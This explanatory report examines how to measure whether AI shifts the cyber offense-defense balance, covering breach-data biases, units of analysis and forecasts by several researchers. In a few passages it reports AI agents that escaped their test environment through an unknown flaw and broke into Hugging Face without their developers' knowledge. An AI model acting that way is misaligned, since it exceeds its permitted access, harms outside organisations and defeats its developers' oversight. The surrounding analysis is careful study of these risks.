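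The FBI's warning is evidence that attackers are trying, but it can't be used to calculate how often they succeed. It is about campaigns, and one campaign can have a single target or thousands. A targeted organisation may also stop the attack.

### Why the counts can mislead

Reporting rules affect the number of recorded incidents and their average cost. The Cyentia Institute attributes the high incident rate among public bodies to stricter disclosure requirements, and suggests that new rules have added many minor data leaks to the record. The median loss from accidental leaks and insider misuse fell to 5 percent of its 2008 level. A new law can therefore make incidents look more common and less costly, even if security hasn't changed.

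Better detection can also raise the number of known breaches. Suppose intruders breach 1,000 organisations one year and half of the victims notice. The next year, intruders breach 700, but 80 percent notice. The number of known breaches rises from 500 to 560 even though the true number falls by 30 percent. AI tools that catch intruders sooner could have this effect, especially in large organisations.

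Recent periods often seem to have had fewer incidents than they did because many incidents are reported late. In the Cyentia Institute's main database, incidents seemed to drop at the end of 2024, but Feedly's sources contained more than 3,500 incidents for that quarter, so the drop came from delayed reporting. An early count for autumn 2026 could be too low for the same reason.

Surveys and case records can seem to disagree because they cover different groups. In Sophos's survey, 48 percent of victims whose data was encrypted paid a ransom, while in Verizon's data 31 percent of ransomware victims paid. But only 56 percent of the attacks in Sophos's survey led to encryption, so if none of the other victims paid, about 27 percent of all those attacked did. Survey results also depend on what respondents noticed and are willing to admit.

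The largest gap in the data is the number of failed attacks. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue explains that an attack has to succeed, be noticed and reach one of the contributors before it can enter the data. The share of breaches that involved ransomware, 48 percent, is therefore not an organisation's chance of a ransomware attack. If defenders stop ten times as many attacks as before, the dataset won't show it.

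A large sample doesn't solve these problems. Verizon puts its margin of error for breaches at no more than 0.9 percentage points, but that covers only chance error in sampling, not the bias from contributors who see unusual cases or victims who don't disclose their breaches. Nobody has a complete list of the year's breaches, or of all the systems attackers could have reached, to check the sample against.

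Evidence that attackers used AI is a poor guide to how many attacks it caused. In the data Verizon analysed, the typical attacker had used or looked into AI help for 15 known techniques. Less than 2.5 percent of the AI-assisted malware used techniques with at most one earlier known example, so AI was mostly helping with familiar methods. This fits the argument that AI makes ordinary attacks cheaper, but the same criminals might have carried out many of them without it. Attackers who run AI on their own computers may leave no sign of it, so a count of known AI attacks can be too low.

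The National Academies report finds no widely accepted way to evaluate how well AI systems attack or defend, or to track their progress. Without one, researchers can't easily check whether breaches rise after AI gets better at a particular step of an attack. They would also need better breach data, because a standard test would not show how many organisations were vulnerable.

### Measurements that would separate hardening from growing exposure

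Healey told Schneier (2025), in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, that the project should start with data companies already publish. This is a practical way to begin, but such data show a trend reliably only if the measured group and the method stay the same. The following measurements would do more to separate safer targets from a growing number of weak ones:

- **Breach rates in a fixed panel of firms.** Researchers would choose firms of each size without regard to past breaches and follow the same ones every year. New firms couldn't then change the average. To detect a rise from 1.5 to 2 percent a year reliably, they would need about 11,000 firms of each size. An insurer the size of Coalition has enough customers for this, though the panel would also need uninsured firms. There aren't enough giant companies, so researchers would have to follow those for many years.
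- **A new random sample each year.** A fixed panel leaves out new firms, which may be the ones adding most of the exposure. If the panel's breach rate stayed at 1 percent while that of each new sample rose to 1.5 percent, the extra risk would come from firms outside the panel. To avoid missing the worst cases, researchers would also have to find out what happened to firms that closed.
- **Attempts as well as successes.** Suppose a firm goes from ten serious attempts a year to 40, while the chance that each succeeds falls from 2 to 1 percent. Its expected breaches double from 0.2 to 0.4 a year, even though its defences have become twice as good. A breach count alone would make the firm look less well defended.
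- **Repeated scans of the whole internet.** Researchers would use the same method each time and count systems with flaws that a stranger could exploit, not just systems that respond. They would need both the number and the share, because the number can rise while the share falls. Scans can't detect stolen passwords or most systems inside private networks, so they would supplement breach records, not replace them.
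- **Comparisons between kinds of attack.** AI can make hands-on intrusions cheaper, but it does little to help someone steal a laptop. If reports of both rose together, a new reporting rule would be a likely explanation. If only intrusions rose, soon after a capable model became widely available, AI would be a more plausible cause.
- **Consistent records of harm.** The Atlantic Council recommends that existing American reporting rules require regularly updated measures of each incident's impact, and that one federal body combine and publish the results. If the records also included the victim's size, the way in and the date of the intrusion, researchers could weight the same incidents by number, money or people affected.

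## Which unit the main claims about AI adopt

Forecasts about AI and hacking depend on the choice of unit as much as breach counts do. In a 2026 survey of American national security professionals, 81 percent thought AI was very likely to improve every listed kind of cyber defence over the next five years, but 57 percent expected it to shift the offense-defense balance towards attackers in the near term. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) published the results in *AI and the Future of National Security*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank.

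If everyone answered both questions, at least 38 percent held both views. The views are compatible because one is about how much defenders will improve and the other about how they will compare with attackers. A defender who becomes twice as effective still loses ground if attackers become three times as effective.

The percentages come from the 42 people, mostly cybersecurity experts, who chose to answer the cyber questions, though a Cybersecurity Dive news brief mentioned only the full survey's 111 respondents. The 57 percent is about 24 people. Even if the 42 were a random sample of such experts, the true share could be as low as 42 percent, so the survey doesn't establish that most experts expect attackers to gain. The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026).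 It closed just before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Four questions about any claim

Four questions make such claims easier to compare:

1. What is the unit: one asset, one attacker facing one defender, or the whole ecosystem?
2. How does the claim weight cases: equally, or by money, people affected or importance?
3. What period does it cover?
4. Does it assume that defenders act, for instance by searching their code and installing fixes?

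The table applies them to nine prominent claims. One comes from Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who wrote *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*.

| Claim | Unit | Weighting | Period | Assumes defenders act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla: "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" | One product, then defenders in general | None given | No dates | Yes |
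| Schneier: the technology favours defenders | A product and its users | None given | No dates | Yes, by patching quickly |
| Maschmeyer: AI helps defence more than attack | A state or large organisation facing an attacker | Emphasis on high-stakes conflicts | Attackers gain first, then defenders | Yes, by adopting AI |
| Chauvin: flaws will become scarce, but live intrusions will favour attackers | Programs, then weak targets everywhere | Cost to vulnerable people | A hard 2026 and 2027, then safer software | Yes for programs, no for weak targets |
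| Murphy and Stone: better tools may not help trailing-edge organisations | One type of organisation facing many attackers | None given | No dates | No |
| Withers: AI may help attackers disproportionately | Single tools and whole attack surfaces | None given | No dates | Partly |
| Lohn: there is no single answer | All three | Several kinds of harm, not combined | Levels of AI ability, no dates | Depends on the argument |
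| National Academies: attackers gain soon, defenders perhaps later | All three | None given | "Near term" and "longer", no dates | Yes, for the later gain |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*: the balance is uncertain | All three | Attacks sorted by type | Mainly 2024 and 2025 | Left open |

Most of these claims include no weighting of targets, so a reader can't tell whether a safer bank would make up for ten breached clinics. Even fewer include dates. Maschmeyer and the National Academies both expect attackers to gain first and defenders later, but neither gives a date for the change, so any number of bad years would fit the forecast.

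Mozilla's claim is narrower in context than on its own. The same post calls its experience hopeful for teams that "get to work", so Mozilla assumes that defenders act. But the evidence comes from one browser with a large security team, while the final sentence refers to defenders in general. Schneier's condition about quick patching extends the claim from Firefox's code to the copies on people's computers.

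Maschmeyer's claim in *Deception and Detection* is mainly about governments. He argues that states that invest in automating defence will probably gain a growing advantage over those that prioritise automating attack. His later article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, *AI in Cyber Conflict*, also covers other organisations. He expects attackers to do well while many organisations are slow to adopt AI, and thinks small and medium-sized firms are probably their most attractive targets. "AI helps defence" is therefore a poor summary of what he expects for a clinic.

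Withers warns that AI may favour attackers, but adds that the net advantage is "not predetermined" and will vary from tool to tool. A headline about which side AI favours omits that variation. Chauvin's position is easier to apply because it gives separate forecasts for programs and for weakly defended targets. Murphy and Stone limit their forecasts to organisations that might not act.

### Claims that combine several units

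Lohn, the National Academies and the Safety Report cover the subject broadly, so they switch between units, sometimes within a paragraph. The next table separates some of their arguments by unit. An engagement is one attacker's attempt to get into one defender's systems.

| Source | One product or organisation | One engagement | The whole ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn | AI can repair old code and set up defences properly | Defenders can run larger models than intruders can use unnoticed | AI adds code to protect and may repeat the same flaw in many products |
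| National Academies | Continuous checking could give an organisation a lasting advantage | Attackers' work is easier to speed up than defenders' | Security must improve across society |
| Safety Report | AI can find flaws and help rewrite large programs | Early 2026 models lost track during long attacks | Attacks are faster and more numerous, but AI's share of the rise is unknown |

Lohn collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 statements about cyber conflict that Healey and two colleagues had gathered. He then considered how each would change with AI at several levels of ability, from assistants that need constant supervision to systems better than any human expert. He identified 44 expected effects, some good for attackers and others for defenders.

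Lohn doubts that a single offense-defense balance is worth defining. People use the phrase for the risk of war, the money each side spends, the damage attacks do, the power to threaten others and the inconvenience of security. The threat of attack causes that inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords, even if nobody breaks in. Spending is also hard to measure, since published estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by six orders of magnitude.

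Lohn is fairly hopeful about individual organisations. NIST's guidance on securing information systems is almost 500 pages long, and much of the work it describes is time-consuming but not difficult. AI could do this work for a small firm that can't hire specialists. Lohn suggests that if expert-level AI became widely available, small organisations might even become harder to attack than large ones, because they have fewer systems to protect. Murphy and Stone expect nearly the opposite, but they are describing what firms are likely to do, while Lohn is describing what the technology would allow.

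Lohn sees defenders as having an advantage in computing power during an engagement. A bank can run a large model next to its own records. An intruder has to run a small model on the bank's machines or send data out to a larger one, and the bank may notice either. Defenders can also slow an intruder, for example by requiring approval before anyone encrypts many files. None of this helps against an attacker who searches public source code on their own computers.

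Lohn expects AI to add more code and more complicated services to the ecosystem, all of which will need protection. One model's recurring flaws could spread to thousands of products, but developers could instruct it to vary its work, which would be difficult to arrange among human programmers. AI could also concentrate the internet around a few companies that fetch information for users. Defenders would have fewer places to guard, but a failure at any of them would do more damage.

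Lohn also notes that analysts usually judge one hack at a time. He expects this to change if AI produces many attacks that are individually minor but serious in total, as has already happened with ransomware. According to CSET's summary of the study, defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if it does their work reliably and they keep up with newly discovered flaws, but this is "far from guaranteed".

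Some of the study's assumptions are out of date. In 2025, Lohn's lowest level described AI that was often too unreliable to work alone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown flaw in their own test environment and broke into Hugging Face without their developers' knowledge, so the study's arguments about more independent AI are no longer hypothetical.

The National Academies start from the argument that AI can speed up attackers' work more than defenders'. Attackers can use AI to research targets, find flaws and write deceptive messages faster. Defenders have to check alarms, coordinate several teams and avoid breaking anything, all of which is harder to speed up. This argument compares one attacker with one defender. Whether attackers will gain overall also depends on how many people will attack and how many organisations will respond. The National Academies address the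 number of attackers by arguing that AI makes sophisticated attacks cheaper and less dependent on expertise.

Their long-run hope is about single organisations. They describe a company that continually checks its systems, repairs flaws and watches for intruders, using one up-to-date picture of everything it runs. Attackers can't easily copy that picture. A defender gains more the better it can see its own systems, so a clinic with no list of its computers would gain little.

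The two phases could therefore happen at the same time. A large bank might already have the lasting advantage while the clinic was still in the dangerous early period. The National Academies compare the present with the late 1990s, when organisations connected computers to the internet faster than they learned to protect them. Professional security teams, reporting rules and cyber insurance developed only after serious incidents. The National Academies expect restrictions on the strongest models to buy time at best, and want better incentives and coordination to help defence spread. Giovanni Vigna, who directs a research institute on AI and cyber threats, likewise says in the National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* that the advantage may move to defenders "with investment and collaboration".

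The Safety Report is the most cautious about the ecosystem. It finds strong evidence that criminals and states use AI, but not that AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. For example, the amount of data stolen by ten major ransomware groups rose by 93 percent, but the report judges AI's contribution to data theft limited and probably secondary. It adds that some of the attackers would probably not have attacked without AI. AI can therefore enable a beginner to attack while having little effect on the total.

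The report also gives a reason defenders may adopt AI more slowly than attackers. Hospitals and power companies need reliable tools, but there is no standard way to check the quality of AI security products. Attackers can use whatever works. A test of how well the tools detect intruders would not measure how quickly defenders adopt them.

The report appeared in February 2026, before Mythos Preview. Its statement that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a whole attack in the real world is out of date since the Hugging Face break-in, but its caution about blaming AI for the rise in attacks still applies.

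### One success or many steps

People who believe attackers have the advantage often point out that an attacker needs only one success, while a defender has to protect everything. Others reply that an attack takes many steps and the defender can catch the intruder at any of them. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* gives both arguments without choosing between them. Both are correct, but the first applies to many attempts and the second to a single attempt.

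Suppose an intrusion takes ten steps and the defender has a 20 percent chance of catching the intruder at each. A single attempt succeeds about 11 percent of the time, so the defender usually wins. But an intruder who tries 20 times has a 90 percent chance of getting in at least once, and one who tries 1,000 similar organisations once each will breach about 107 of them.

Suppose AI raises the chance of detection to 30 percent at each step. An attempt then succeeds 2.8 percent of the time, which is a large improvement for any one organisation. But if AI also lets attackers make 4,000 attempts instead of 1,000, they breach about 113 organisations, slightly more than before.

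This calculation treats the attempts as independent. Lohn points out that failed attacks reveal attackers' methods and that defenders often share this information automatically. The thousandth organisation targeted should therefore be better prepared than the first, but only if it receives and uses the updates.

### Disagreements that remain

Stating the unit removes several apparent conflicts. Mozilla can be right about Firefox while Murphy and Stone are right about a firm with old software and no security staff. Maschmeyer and the National Academies expect a similar sequence, and both say the later gain depends on adoption, although they seem to disagree about which side AI favours.

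They do disagree about detection, where both use the same unit. Maschmeyer thinks AI is best at recognising intruders, while the National Academies list monitoring and checking alarms among the tasks that are hard to speed up. Maschmeyer cites Hugging Face, whose own AI agents helped it detect the intruders almost at once. The intruders were OpenAI's agents, and they had been conspicuous, taking 17,600 actions in four days. But they still got into the network, so quick detection limited the damage at best. Defenders may also be unable to use a capable tool when they need it. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Claude models, the models' safeguards blocked the attempt, so the company turned to Chinese models that anyone can download.

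Another disagreement is over how quickly fixes spread, which Schneier's support for Mozilla depends on. Lohn thinks AI could help most by testing updates, since writing them has seldom been the main delay. If administrators trusted updates more, they could install them sooner. But more frequent updates mean more restarts and more chances to break other systems, so producing updates faster could make some owners more reluctant to install them.

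The best new evidence does not reach this point. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the large American firms that got early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. Relative to the firms without access, the American firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds from 1.4 percent, but the number exploited did not change.

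The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall while the number they exploit stays the same. Suppose a firm discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them. If it then discloses 2,800 and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls from 1.4 to 0.5 percent, but its customers face as many exploited flaws as before. Mosk interprets the result as a sign that firms are finding flaws before attackers do. That is plausible, and the extra fixes may have prevented later attacks. But Mosk has no data on whether customers installed the fixes, and therefore limits the conclusions to disclosure and repair.

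**Whether flaws run out** matters even within Mozilla's own unit. If Withers is right that complex software has an effectively endless supply of flaws, Firefox's developers could fix them quickly for years without winning decisively. If Mozilla and Chauvin are right, the old flaws become scarce and the result depends mainly on new code. Lohn says defenders using AI on a large scale may find most of the flaws, or may have to redesign software so that it contains fewer. Choosing a different unit doesn't settle this disagreement, because they are all talking about programs.

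Experts in the IST survey disagreed about whether small organisations will invest. Some hoped that AI would help small and medium-sized defenders keep up with basic maintenance. Others expected it to widen the gap between them and rich companies while making crime cheaper. Both groups could be right about what the tools can do, but they differ about who will buy, install and supervise them. Murphy and Stone's doubts are also about who will do this.

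### Products with billions of users and clinics with none to spare

There is a good case for judging AI by its effect on individual products, because a few products protect billions of people. Suppose better code lowers the yearly chance of a compromise by 0.1 percentage points for each of a browser's one billion users, preventing a million compromises. If the yearly chance of a breach meanwhile rises by two percentage points at each of a million small organisations, there are 20,000 more breaches. If each event counts equally, the compromises prevented outnumber the added breaches by 50 to one.

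But a breach at a clinic can affect all its patients. If each of the 20,000 breaches harms more than 50 people as badly as a compromised browser harms its user, the total harm increases. The comparison therefore favours the product view if every event counts equally, but may not if every person does.

Work on major products can also help products that get less attention. Outside researchers earn rewards by reporting flaws, and the firms with Mythos Preview began to find many of those flaws first. Mosk found that researchers who had worked only on those firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were no less active than before. Someone who measured only the products of firms with Mythos Preview would miss this benefit.

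The argument for looking at the whole ecosystem is that harm tends to fall where protection is missing. One respondent to the IST survey thought the most endangered targets were "under-resourced operators of essential services", such as water and rural power. These operators have few users compared with a browser, but their users can't easily switch to another supplier. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, worries that many such operators will lack AI tools even if large companies and the government deploy AI well, and wants a programme that gives these defenders priority.

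An ecosystem total is also of little use to a browser maker or a clinic deciding what to do next, because it combines the results of thousands of separate decisions. Mozilla can't lower the number of neglected water systems, and it shouldn't stop fixing Firefox because that number has grown. A government deciding where to spend money needs the total and a breakdown of who is still unprotected.

### One claim rewritten

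Suppose an insurer reads that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" and considers lowering its premiums for clinics. With the missing details added, Mozilla's claim might become:

Over the next few years, a well-staffed software team can leave attackers few usable flaws in its product if it searches all the code with the best models and users install the fixes within days. This claim counts every installed copy equally.

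This version would still be a forecast, since researchers keep finding serious flaws in Firefox. If it is right, a software company has a reason to spend more on AI search, and a clinic has a reason to choose products that update themselves. The forecast is much less useful to the insurer. If browser flaws account for 10 percent of breaches at clinics and better code prevents 90 percent of those, total breaches fall by 9 percent. But if attackers with better tools also cause 10 percent more breaches by every other route, the total returns to its original level.

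The insurer needs a different claim, such as "a clinic with fewer than 50 employees will be less likely to suffer a breach in 2027 than in 2026, even if it patches as slowly as it does now". Fewer flaws in Firefox would be a small part of the evidence for that claim. The insurer would also need to know how often attackers try to breach clinics, what they exploit when they succeed, and whether the clinics have changed anything.
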